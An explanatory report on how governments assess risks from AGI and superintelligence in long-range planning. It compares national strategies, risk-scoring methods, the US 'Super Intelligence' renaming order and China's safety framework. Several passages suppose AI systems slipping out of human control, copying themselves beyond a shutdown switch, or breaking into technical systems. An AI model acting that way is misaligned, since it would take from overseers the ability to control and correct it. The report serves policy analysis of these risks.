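# How governments assess the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence in long-range planning

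## What governments are planning for and how risk is assessed

Governments have published national strategies for artificial intelligence (AI) since 2016. Some now also plan for AI that would match people at most mental work, or far exceed them. Planners have no record of past events, as they do for floods and epidemics, and they disagree about what such AI would be, when it might arrive and what harm it could do. So they borrow methods from emergency planning, corporate strategy and safety engineering, and their assessments depend a good deal on the method they pick.

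### The terms, and the risk that goes with each

Augmented intelligence is AI that people use as a tool to extend their own work while still making the decisions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most mental tasks at least as well as people do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. Transformative AI is defined by its effects. It is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it counts as AGI. For example, a few specialised systems that automated most of chemistry and engineering could be transformative without being general, while an AGI that cost more to run than the workers it could replace might change very little.

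The danger of augmented intelligence lies mostly in how people use it. They may do harm with it, or rely on it until they can no longer check its work or manage without it. One example of augmented intelligence is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the Pentagon to support command and control and to combine intelligence from many sources. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a former US military official who pointed to how interwoven Maven is with military networks and feared that without transparency people would misuse or misapply AI.

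AGI adds an economic danger. Employers who can use machines for most mental work need fewer people, and if that happened across many occupations within a few years, governments would lose income tax just as more people claimed support. The main worry with superintelligence is loss of control, where an AI system acts outside human control and regaining control is difficult or impossible. Governments can prosecute criminals and pay benefits to displaced workers, but they may have no remedy against a system that plans better than their officials do.

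These risks accumulate. Criminal misuse remains a risk with AGI, and becomes a more serious one. Loss of control is also a concern before superintelligence. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 already calls for controls to stop models from breaking into technical systems in unintended ways, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

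### Where the lines fall

The definitions above are common but not settled. Karl Mueller, a political scientist, told a podcast by RAND (2026), an American policy research organisation, that he and his co-author David Frelinger use AGI as shorthand for AI that is as good as people or better at "a fairly wide range of functions", can do much of the work of improving itself, and is considerably more advanced than anything available now. Each part is open to dispute. "A fairly wide range" is less demanding than "most mental tasks". Many definitions do not require self-improvement. And because Mueller's definition compares AGI with present systems, the threshold rises as AI improves.

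Definitions of superintelligence also vary. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* describes it as a theoretical stage at which machines surpass people in every domain, the last step after "narrow" AI and human-equivalent AGI. Vincent says that academia and industry usually use the term for hypothetical systems that exceed human-level general intelligence, which is a much weaker requirement. A machine that surpassed every scientist and lawyer but wrote worse novels than people do would be superintelligent by Vincent's definition but not by Business Today's.

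Two officials could therefore agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree on whether it counts as AGI. This matters little for most of the RAND argument, which Mueller said holds for any advanced AI with similar abilities, whether or not it is a single general system. But it matters a great deal when a law or a budget depends on the definition of AGI.

Present AI systems already strain the categories used to describe them. Business Today's label for today's AI, "single-task systems", does not fit general-purpose models that do both security and clerical work. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and by December 2026 those models can do skilled security work. In May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described a new class of models that find security flaws in software with extraordinary speed and precision. The first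 was Mythos, which its developer Anthropic withheld from the public over safety concerns, and by then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched it. Since then, American AI companies have made discoveries that bear on the security of encryption now in use. TNOnline's *EUA* (2026), a Brazilian news report, recounts that White House officials and the companies discussed these discoveries in early December and repeated the government's view that they pose no immediate, widespread threat. General-purpose models also do clerical work for the state. MeriTalk reported that America.gov, a federal portal that opened in September, uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to answer plain-language questions about public services.

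### "Super Intelligence" in American documents

President Donald Trump complicated the vocabulary further on 29 September 2026 with Executive Order 14434, which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the order in full. MeriTalk quoted Trump's explanation that the technology is "not artificial. It's very powerful." Hindustan Times attributed the change to public hostility, citing a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI.

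Under section 3 of the order, "Super Intelligence" covers exactly the technologies that Congress had already defined as artificial intelligence. That definition, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, includes any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, for objectives that people have defined. A bank's fraud filter would seem to qualify as easily as Mythos does. Vincent notes that the new term marks no technical milestone and changes no existing regulation. In October, the Marine Corps similarly told its personnel that the technologies and the rules on security, privacy, purchasing and responsible use remained the same, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

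The phrase is easy to misread because it suggests superintelligence, its legal scope is all AI, and the justification in section 1 of the order, that frontier systems "increasingly amplify human ingenuity", is close to a description of augmented intelligence.

In November the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office, but its existing programmes continued uninterrupted. The "Super Intelligence Force" that *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported in October is also a task force on AI. Agencies need not revise older documents, so a federal paper from August and another from November may use different words for the same software. Mentions of "Super Intelligence" will rise steeply after September because of the order, so counting them is not a reliable way to judge how seriously Washington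 takes superintelligence.

The opposite mistake is also possible. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that Rep. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called after the November elections for a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence. Ansari meant the word in its older sense, but under the executive branch's definition her ban would also cover fraud filters. Translation can add to the confusion by removing the space and capital letters that are the only visible difference between the two terms. TNOnline's report calls the subject of the White House accord "superinteligência", the ordinary Portuguese word for superintelligence, though it does explain that this is Trump's name for AI.

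The order offers no replacement for the term "artificial general intelligence" and no way to distinguish superintelligence as researchers define it. Federal officials will need both soon, because Congress has told the Pentagon to set up a committee to study the military implications of advanced AI, including AGI (the bill is covered in DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025)). The committee's report is due by 31 January 2027, according to the summary in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

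The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to send Trump draft legislation with a definition of "Super Intelligence" that reflects the capabilities described in section 1, and to assess whether it should modify or replace the existing definition. No draft appears to have become public by early December. The adviser may still have met the deadline, because, as Arnold & Porter pointed out, the order leaves open whether the proposal will be made public. Only Congress can change the statutory definition. If it did, every law that relies on the present wording could start or stop applying to some products.

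Trump has kept promoting the term "super intelligence", and at the end of November he said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, would soon make it mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) noted that a binding requirement would probably need a formal rulemaking and could face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. If the commission succeeded, the ambiguity in government papers would also appear in company filings.

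### Four ways of assessing risk

Governments have long assessed risk by scoring likelihood and impact. Officials list possible emergencies in a risk register, estimate how likely each one is within a fixed period and how much harm it would do, and place both estimates on a scale, often from 1 to 5. The method is based on a simple formula, expected loss = probability × loss. A flood with a 10% chance of happening this year that would cost £1 billion has an expected loss of £100 million, and so does a chemical accident with a 1% chance and a cost of £10 billion. A finance ministry can use these figures to compare risks and decide where to spend first.

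Scenarios are coherent descriptions of possible futures, without probabilities attached. They are meant for testing plans, not for predicting what will happen. Scenario writers usually pick the uncertainties that matter most, such as how capable AI becomes and who controls it, and give each one contrasting values. They then write up a few consistent combinations and test a policy against all of them to see where it fails. The UK government has published a set of such scenarios for AI in 2030. A policy that passes every scenario can still fail in a future that the set left out, and readers tend to treat the most vivid scenario as a forecast even when told it isn't one.

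A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that a company or a law says must trigger specified safeguards. Setting one doesn't require predicting when dangerous AI will arrive. Whoever sets the threshold decides what a model would have to be able to do to be dangerous, designs tests for that ability, and makes an if-then commitment to take a named measure, such as tightening security or halting release, if a model passes. The large AI companies have built their safety frameworks this way. The approach works only if the tests detect the ability in time and people keep the commitment when doing so is expensive. Lawmakers sometimes use computing power as the threshold instead, because it is easier to measure. Landes describes companion bills from Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar that would pause work on systems whose training takes more than 10^25 operations until a federal review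 process exists. An inspector can check that number, but it is an imperfect measure of ability because better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same computing power.

Testing response capabilities starts by assuming that a crisis has begun. These capabilities are what a government can do in an emergency, whatever caused it, such as noticing the problem, establishing who is in charge, reaching the company that runs the system, disconnecting it, and keeping hospitals and payments going without it. Officials run an exercise to find out which of these they cannot do. Even a simple question can expose a gap. In November 2026, Vincent asked the Pentagon who was running the Maven programme, and its spokespeople declined to confirm a name. The department presumably knows, but Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, and others told Vincent that Congress, contractors and the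 troops who depend on such tools also need to know who is accountable. An exercise can only rehearse an event that someone has thought of, and the rehearsed response might not work against a superintelligence.

### Deep uncertainty

Deep uncertainty is a situation in which experts cannot agree on probabilities or even on the range of outcomes. Floods involve ordinary uncertainty, because a century of measurements gives a usable estimate of how often a river floods, even though nobody knows whether it will flood this winter. No such measurements exist for AGI and superintelligence. Frelinger compared the transition to AGI to running an unmapped rapid, where a route that looked safe can end at a boulder nobody could see from upstream.

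Disagreement among experts affects risk scoring most, because scoring requires a probability. Suppose, hypothetically, that three expert panels put the chance of a severe loss-of-control event in the next decade at 0.1%, 2% and 20%. For the same loss, the highest estimate gives an expected loss 200 times the lowest. Averaging the estimates does not solve the problem. The ordinary mean is about 7.4%, nearly all of it from the third panel, and without that panel it falls to about 1%. The geometric mean, which is less sensitive to high values, is about 1.6%. An official could move the risk several places up or down the register by choosing a different formula, without any new evidence about AI.

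Scoring impact on a five-point scale is also a problem, because a disaster that kills thousands may get the same top score as one that ends civilisation.

Assessment is also difficult because the danger from AGI, unlike the height of a river, depends partly on what governments believe about it. More data would not remove this difficulty. Mueller and Frelinger argue that when states see AI as a winner-take-all race, they act less predictably and misread one another more, which makes conflict more likely. An official assessment that encouraged this view could therefore raise the risk it was meant to measure.

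Scoring is still useful because a register forces officials to compare dangers, and a danger left off because nobody could score it may well get no money. Governments can use scenarios, thresholds and response tests without agreeing on a probability, which is a major advantage here. But a finance minister choosing between flood walls and a team to handle AI emergencies still has to judge, at least roughly, how likely each is to be needed.

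## What national AI strategies have said about AGI

Governments that mentioned AGI in their early AI strategies decided in a paragraph or two whether it belonged in the plan, and they reached different answers. They did not score it in a risk register or write scenarios about it. American officials judged in 2016 that AGI was too far off to have much effect on policy, and German ministries left it out of their plan in 2018. Russia made it a research aim in 2019, and the UK government called it a risk in 2021.

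### Reasons for setting AGI aside

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) contains the fullest early argument about AGI. It was published by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across US federal agencies. The council defined AGI as a notional future system that behaves at least as intelligently as a person "across the full range of cognitive tasks". This definition is stricter than one based on "most mental tasks", because a machine that failed at one kind of thinking would not qualify. In the covering letter, President Barack Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, and chief technology officer, Megan Smith, wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to show broad human-level intelligence in the next 20 years, a period ending in October 2036.

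The council gave a fair account of the fear that an AI good enough at designing AI could build a better one, which could build a better one still, until people could no longer understand or control the machines. At worst, the council wrote, humanity could become extinct. It nevertheless concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

The council's main reason was that the government should adopt almost the same policies in the near and medium term whether or not the fears were justified. Officials would prepare for extreme risks by dealing with existing security, privacy and safety problems and by funding research on more capable systems. If that is right, they can act without first agreeing on the probability of AGI, which avoids the main difficulty with risk scoring. But the argument fails if some precautions are worth taking only because of AGI.

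The forecast that AGI would not arrive within 20 years had weaker support. The council cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers who responded thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. Anyone who held that view and also agreed with Holdren and Smith would have had to assign nearly all of that probability to the last four years or so before 2040. The council also cited a review which found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips, so a 20-year forecast is open to the same doubt.

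The council wanted a way to notice if it was wrong, so it asked researchers how the government could tell that AGI was getting close. Some suggested watching for a single system that could handle a much wider range of loosely defined tasks, such as all the routine cleaning in a house. Others suggested looking for one method that replaced several specialised ones, or for a solution to a hard technical problem such as transfer learning (applying what a model learned in one task to another). The council recommended that a federal subcommittee monitor such milestones and report regularly to senior officials. It also recommended that the government watch for them abroad and that companies say when one was likely to be reached soon.

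These milestones resemble capability thresholds, but the council did not write down what the government would do once AI reached one. Its example of transfer learning was a model that learned to translate English into Spanish and could then quickly learn Chinese-to-French translation or Russian poetry. General-purpose chatbots now do all of these.

In December the White House released the first follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), on how AI would change jobs and the American economy over the coming years and decades. The council's October summary had already given the economists' view that automation would hurt lower-wage jobs most. That expectation is reasonable for the specialised AI of 2016, but AGI would also compete with lawyers, analysts and economists.

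Germany defined its approach to AI in a way that excluded AGI. In the German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018), three ministries divided AI research into two schools, "strong" and "weak". They defined "strong" AI as systems that match or exceed people's intellectual capabilities, which covers both AGI and superintelligence, and "weak" AI as systems that solve specific problems. The government chose the "weak" approach and listed five fields within it, including robotics, machine-based proof and pattern recognition.

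The ministries gave no forecast or argument for this choice, so it is unclear whether they thought strong AI was impossible, distant or not their concern. The boundary is also outdated, because they placed machine learning under pattern recognition, on the "weak" side, and companies now use machine learning to build general-purpose models. A government that funds only AI for specific problems can't stop the same techniques from producing something more general.

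Two years later, the German Federal Government (2020) updated the strategy. It kept the original definition, raised planned spending from €3 billion to €5 billion by 2025, and gave new weight to pandemic control and the environment. Officials also compiled indicators on companies' use of AI, university teaching, scientific publications and public attitudes. These could show how quickly German firms were adopting AI (about 6% of those in one survey used it), but they would have given little warning of AGI.

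### AGI as a goal and as a danger

The European Commission's expert group on AI was more cautious in its ethics guidelines of April 2019, which listed possible longer-term concerns after more immediate ones such as autonomous weapons and AI that people mistake for a human being. The group reasoned that the harm could be very large and the uncertainty was great, so it recommended regular reassessment. A footnote gave AGI and superintelligence as examples of longer-term concerns, and added that many people considered them unrealistic. This modest recommendation didn't require the group's members to agree on whether AGI is possible.

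Russia's national AI strategy includes AGI, under the name "strong AI", as an aim of research. President Vladimir Putin approved the strategy in October 2019, and it is available in English as *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019) from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Its goals for 2024 and 2030 are meant to make Russia a leading AI power. Putin's 2024 revision kept strong AI as a research aim.

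The strategy's definition of ordinary AI is easy to mistake for a definition of AGI. According to TASS, the Russian state news agency, it covers technology that can simulate human cognitive functions and get results at least comparable to those of human intellectual activity. A program that does this only for chess would fit, because the definition as TASS reported it does not mention the breadth that AGI also needs. The planning that followed was mostly practical. An implementing document that CSET published in English lists support for research as the first objective, followed by better software and more accessible data.

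The UK went furthest in treating AGI as a danger. Its *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, says the government takes seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the unforeseeable changes it would bring. Non-aligned here means pursuing goals other than those people intended. The sentence opens a short passage on long-term safety, and the next paragraph covers deepfakes, disinformation and attacks on infrastructure.

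Under the strategy, the Office for AI, then the government's AI policy unit, was to coordinate work across departments to assess long-term risks, including a check on how much technical expertise the government had. Ministers promised to monitor progress in AI more precisely and quickly, and to consider "narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue". They also promised to work with defence officials, the security services and leading researchers on how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks.

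None of these promises had its own deadline or budget. The strategy set a date of early 2022 for a White Paper on regulation, and the government missed it by about a year. Given that delay, an undated commitment to assess catastrophic risk would have been easy to neglect. Still, the commitment gave people outside government a text they could hold ministers to, which the German strategy did not.

### Do official documents ignore AGI?

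Researchers in Athens examined official AI documents from eleven countries and the EU, together with texts from bodies such as the African Union and UNESCO, in *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge* (Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues, May 2025). They reported that none of the national documents addressed AGI, which seems to contradict much of the history above.

They made a qualitative comparison of how each government handles risk, safety, auditing and public participation. They also counted ten keywords in the documents and divided the counts by the length of each text. The keywords were risk, trustworthiness, privacy, reliability, intellectual property, safe, secure, liability, ethic and explainable. "Risk" made up 0.885% of the words in the Australian documents, 0.742% in the British and 0.516% in the American, but only 0.046% in the Chinese.

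AGI was not one of the ten keywords, so the table of counts cannot support the finding about it. That finding rests on the separate observation that the term AGI does not appear in the documents. The researchers describe no search for synonyms such as "strong AI" or "general-purpose AI", although a government could address the technology under another name. Their abstract is also worded more strongly than their conclusion.

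The choice of documents matters even more. For most of the governments discussed here, the sample leaves out the text that mentions AGI:

| Government | What the Athens researchers read | Where AGI or strong AI comes up |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Two 2025 budget-office memos on how agencies use and buy AI | 2016 White House report |
| United Kingdom | 2025 AI Opportunities Action Plan and a 2025 House of Lords bill | 2021 strategy |
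| European Union | AI Act of 2024 | 2019 ethics guidelines |
| Germany | Nothing | 2018 strategy |
| Russia | 2019 strategy, 2024 amendments, an ethics code and two laws | 2019 strategy and 2024 amendments |

The American memos are instructions to federal agencies about risk management and procurement, so there is little reason to expect them to discuss AGI. For China, the researchers used regulations on algorithms and generative AI and left out the 2017 national development plan.

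Russia is the real counterexample because its strategy was in the sample. The finding holds for Russia only if it means that the strategy doesn't use the English term AGI. The keyword table has no row for Russia, but the researchers included it in their qualitative comparison and listed "No comprehensive AGI law" among its gaps.

The counts also need careful interpretation. All the Chinese percentages are close to multiples of 0.046%, the percentage that a single use of "risk" would produce in a text of about 2,160 words. The figure for "risk" probably describes one short regulation, although the appendix lists several, and it is weak evidence of how much Chinese officials worry about risk.

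Koundouri and colleagues also looked at academic publishing and found 1,639 papers on AI law and 1,015 on AGI. Because the number of papers on AI law was growing faster, they thought there was hope that lawmakers would cope with AGI. This inference is weak, partly because they measured growth by fitting curves to ten years of data, and the curve for AI law had six adjustable coefficients, so a close fit was almost certain. A growing legal literature also doesn't mean that any government has a plan. The researchers say that without a consistent definition of AGI, it is difficult to judge whether current policies are adequate.

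A narrower version of their result is probably right, namely that recent laws and administrative rules rarely mention AGI, while general strategies sometimes do. The researchers suggest that lawmakers may think existing laws are enough, or may intend to write special ones after someone builds AGI. Waiting would be a poor plan if AGI arrived quickly, since a legislature can take years to pass a law.

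### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

More recent policies tend to cover some of the abilities that make AGI worrying without naming AGI. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026 and treats two kinds of AI separately. "High-impact" AI is AI in sensitive uses that could affect life, safety or basic rights. "High-performance" AI is defined partly by the computing power used in training, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, and its developers must take safety measures.

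A hospital's diagnostic program could be high-impact without being high-performance. A very large model could be high-performance before anyone had found a use for it, so the law can apply to a powerful general model as soon as its developer finishes training it. The threshold is ten times the one in the bills from Sanders and Casar in the US Congress, and it is just as imperfect a measure of ability.

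Japan's AI Promotion Act, in full force since September 2025, relies on persuasion. It created a strategy headquarters and provides for a national plan. Officials can request information, issue guidance and publicise misuse that harms people's rights, but the act has no fines or criminal penalties for companies. This fits the government's stated wish, quoted by Koundouri and colleagues, to make Japan the most AI-friendly country in the world. The powers are the same whether or not a system is AGI, so officials could ask an AGI developer what it had built but could not force it to stop.

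Canada has concentrated on the government's own use of AI. A proposed law on AI and data lapsed, and the main recent document is a 2025–2027 strategy for the federal public service. A separate directive requires risk assessments and human oversight when public bodies automate decisions. These are sensible precautions for augmented intelligence, but they would not help much against a privately owned system that had escaped its operator's control.

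Other governments have dealt with parts of the problem. In January 2026, Singapore issued a voluntary framework for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out several steps through software tools before a person reviews the result. India's November 2025 guidelines propose an AI safety institute and an incident database. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that present systemic risk, and a voluntary code is meant to help them comply. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 has more than 90 actions on innovation, infrastructure, government adoption and international policy.

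Such different measures are hard to compare. In August 2026, Prabhakar and colleagues published a framework intended to make the comparison more systematic, covering seven countries and the EU. Evaluators use 25 criteria in five categories to score a government's laws, strategies, budgets and guidance as a whole from 1 to 5. A 1 means a defined search found nothing. A 2 means the government acknowledges an issue without a specific commitment or anyone in charge of it, a 3 means a concrete but incomplete provision, and a 5 means a fully specified one.

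No country has a score for adapting to AGI yet, because the researchers built the scoring system but left scoring countries to future work. They give example scores only for legal force. The EU and South Korea would get 5 for their AI laws, and Singapore would get 2 for its main governance framework, which is detailed but not binding.

Some of the framework's questions bear on AGI. Part of the safety standards criterion covers advanced or general-purpose systems, and governments can earn credit there without using the term AGI. The long-term governance criterion covers misuse, concentration, and whether critical services can continue. The adaptability criterion covers whether a government monitors technical change and has a defined process for updating its policies.

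These questions carry little weight in the total. Each category counts for 20% of the overall score, and the two categories concerned have five equally weighted criteria each, so one criterion counts for 4%. A government that went from 1 to 5 on adaptability would gain 0.16 points on the five-point scale, or 0.32 if it also went from 1 to 5 on long-term governance. Two countries could differ completely in their readiness for AGI and still have almost the same total, which is one reason to follow the researchers' advice and look at the category results first.

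A strategy can also be adaptable without planning for AGI. Germany excluded strong AI from its 2018 strategy but scheduled a revision for 2020 and carried it out, so it might have scored quite well on adaptability. The UK's sentence about non-aligned AGI would probably earn a 2 for long-term governance on its own, and perhaps a 3 if the evaluator also counted the Office for AI's coordinating role.

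Two of the framework's rules would have helped the Athens researchers. Evaluators who cannot tell from their search whether a provision exists must mark the item "not scorable" rather than give it a 1. They must also list every document they used and the date they stopped looking. Under those rules, the researchers would have replaced the claim that the American government does not address AGI with the narrower, true claim that two American memos do not mention it.

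A country could rank near the top of wider AI rankings without having a plan for losing control of an AI system. The 2025 Government AI Readiness Index, for instance, rates 195 governments on how well they could use AI for public benefit, based on matters such as government capacity and data infrastructure.

### The case for leaving AGI out

The oldest reason for leaving AGI out of a national strategy is that it is speculative. The National Science and Technology Council cited a review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, most of which put AGI about 20 years away. Officials who had built programmes around those dates would have wasted a lot of money. This poor record is a reason to distrust any confident date, whether early or late. The council also reported that experts' dates ranged from 2030 to centuries away, and the early end of that range fell within the decade covered by the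 UK's 2021 strategy.

A second objection is that talk of AGI distracts from present harms. Ministers have limited time, and a dramatic danger may draw their attention away from less dramatic but real problems such as biased hiring software. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared fear of hostile AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Baum (2016), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* six days before the White House report, thought it was unhelpful to argue over which danger is more serious. He thought governments lacked the expertise to make good AI policy of any kind, partly because private companies paid so well. Closer links with people in the field, he argued, would reduce both short-term and long-term threats.

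Baum's point weakens the objection, though it doesn't show that a strategy has to mention AGI. A government could employ the experts to work on recruitment software and call on them later for more serious problems. The council recommended something close to this.

The strongest objection today is that AGI is the wrong thing to plan for. In the paper introducing its 2030 scenarios, the UK government argued that a model's risks come from its capabilities and how people use it, not from how wide a range of tasks it can do as well as a person. A model that could design a pathogen would be dangerous even if it did everything else badly. Officials who waited for AGI before acting would first have to win an argument about how to define it, and would then act too late.

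Assessing each AI capability separately seems right for laws and safety tests, and South Korea has shown that a legislature can regulate very large models without defining AGI. But officials who assess capabilities only separately may miss what happens when one system has all of them. A system that could only find security flaws would need a person to direct it, while one that could also plan, persuade people and earn money might not. Breadth also matters for employment, because displaced workers can retrain for another occupation only if the same system cannot do that job too.

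The council's 2016 argument has also weakened here. It works for policies that are worth having whether or not AGI arrives, such as better computer security. But some precautions are worth having only if AGI arrives, and officials who disagree about how likely that is may disagree about those precautions too. Suppose that a team trained to shut down a runaway AI system costs £10 million, is useless otherwise, and would prevent £10 billion of damage in an AGI emergency. The team is worth its cost if the chance of such an emergency is above 0.1%, because 0.1% of £10 billion is £10 million. An official who puts the chance at 2% expects the team to prevent £200 million of damage and would fund it, while one who puts it at 0.01% would rather spend the money elsewhere.

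Governments may have had few useful precautions of this kind to take in 2016. They have more now that companies run general-purpose models that can find and exploit security flaws. A strategy can take account of this without a chapter on AGI, but some official has to be responsible for checking whether the old assumptions still hold. The council gave that job to a subcommittee and the UK government gave it to the Office for AI, but neither wrote down what would happen if the assumptions no longer held.

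## China's planning from 2017 to the 2026 talks on superintelligence

In 2017 the Chinese government set targets for AI through 2030, and most of its planning since has been about industry. General AI takes up half a sentence in the Five-Year Plan that the legislature passed in March 2026. Chinese officials and experts have written more about losing control of AI, but their fullest account is in a non-binding framework. China and the United States have also agreed to open a channel for warnings about AI incidents, though neither government has explained publicly how it will work.

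### The 2017 plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. The targets below come from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

| Year | Overall aim | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
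| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First AI laws, and the ability to assess and control AI security |
| 2030 | Be the world's main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More complete laws and ethical norms |

The core industry would have to grow by about 21% a year from 2020 to reach its 2030 target. The safety goals have dates but no numbers, so it is much harder to tell whether the government has met them. The industrial target has lasted into 2026. The newsletter *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Zheng Shanjie, who heads the state's economic planning agency, cited a projection of more than 10 trillion yuan in AI-related output by 2030.

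One of the plan's main lines of research is hybrid-augmented intelligence (translated by DigiChina as "hybrid enhanced intelligence"), in which people and machines work as one system. The State Council wanted platforms for cars that a person and a computer drive together, for security at nuclear power stations and for assessing risks in industrial development. In such a car, the software might steer and brake while the driver watches for situations the software cannot handle.

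Hybrid intelligence is close to augmented intelligence, but the machine may share the decisions as well as the work. The State Council also hoped for hybrid systems whose learning and reflection would match or exceed human levels, and it listed autonomous systems under the same heading. Unlike Germany's choice of "weak" AI a year later, China's hybrid research was not meant to exclude machines that equal people. A person paired with a machine that thinks faster and better may end up approving decisions they cannot check.

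The State Council named changes in employment, privacy violations, and challenges to international relations and law as risks. It told officials to concentrate on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. It also told them to build an early-warning system for AI security, develop tests and indicators, certify products, and prepare solutions for emergencies in "complex AI scenarios". Supervision would have two tiers, one holding designers accountable and the other covering how people use the product.

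The State Council listed what the government would need before it could estimate how likely any danger was or describe how an emergency might unfold, but it didn't make those assessments itself. It assigned a new office in the Ministry of Science and Technology to carry out the plan, with annual reviews.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

Experts working under China's internet regulator supplied much of the missing detail seven years later, in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (September 2024). TC260 is the committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* likens this first version to a declaration of goals and principles. The framework already covered AI slipping beyond human control, but as an extreme case in which the AI develops self-awareness. That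 is an unhelpful way to picture the danger, because a program with no awareness can do damage outside anyone's control while pursuing an ordinary task.

TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, with contributions from universities, research laboratories and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) counts nearly thirty risks in version 2.0. The new or expanded ones include falling demand for labour, terrorists learning from AI how to make biological or nuclear weapons, and criminals retraining open models, which anyone can download and modify.

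A new appendix on trustworthy AI puts loss of control first. The drafters wanted people to keep the final decision at critical stages, and proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the attention to extreme risks one of the most important changes. In a commentary on the regulator's website, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote that the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival, according to China Daily, a state newspaper.

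A circuit breaker is a sensible precaution for a system that runs in one company's data centre, but it does little once the system has copied itself elsewhere, and nobody can switch off an open model that thousands of people have downloaded. This gap is awkward for China, whose premier, Li Qiang, promised in March 2026 to support open-source AI. Sheehan and Singer found the framework's approach to the risks of open models unsatisfying, since it only calls for better assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to others.

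Version 2.0 also introduced a system for grading risk on five levels, from low to extremely serious. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists three criteria for the grade: what the AI is used for, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. Unlike a risk register, this method doesn't require a probability, so experts who disagree about the chance of a disaster might still agree on a grade. But a powerful model that its developer is still testing has no customers and perhaps no settled use, so it could score low on two of the three criteria. The drafters left it to each industry's regulators to adapt the system.

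The framework's influence depends on what regulators do with it. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risk. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States would. They also think the framework is aimed mainly at Chinese officials and developers, which makes it better evidence of real concern than a document written for diplomats.

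### General AI and emergencies in the Five-Year Plan

The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, carries far more political weight. EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, renders the half-sentence on general AI as "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The translators added "actively", since the Chinese sentence, reproduced in the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, has only "explore".

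The Chinese term is also ambiguous, since it can mean either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or general-purpose AI, which arguably includes today's chatbots. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* treats the plan's phrase as the first explicit mention of AGI in a major national policy document, but reads the word "explore" as a hedge. Planners may doubt that building ever larger models is the only route to AGI, or may not want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept.

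The safety passages are longer. The government promises to manage AI risks over a system's whole life, with security monitoring, early warning and emergency response. According to the newsletter on the plan, this wording comes from remarks that President Xi Jinping made to the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, in April 2025. However, the only specific dangers in the passage on regulating AI are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. These passages do not specify who would lead the response to an AI system that no one could stop, or what they would do.

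In the *People's Daily* at the time of the legislature's session, former industry minister Miao Wei proposed that several departments share a system for managing AI security emergencies and hold regular drills. Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the security company Qi-Anxin, warned during the same session that AI with "superhuman" abilities could escape human control. Both men sit on an advisory body, so their statements were not government policy.

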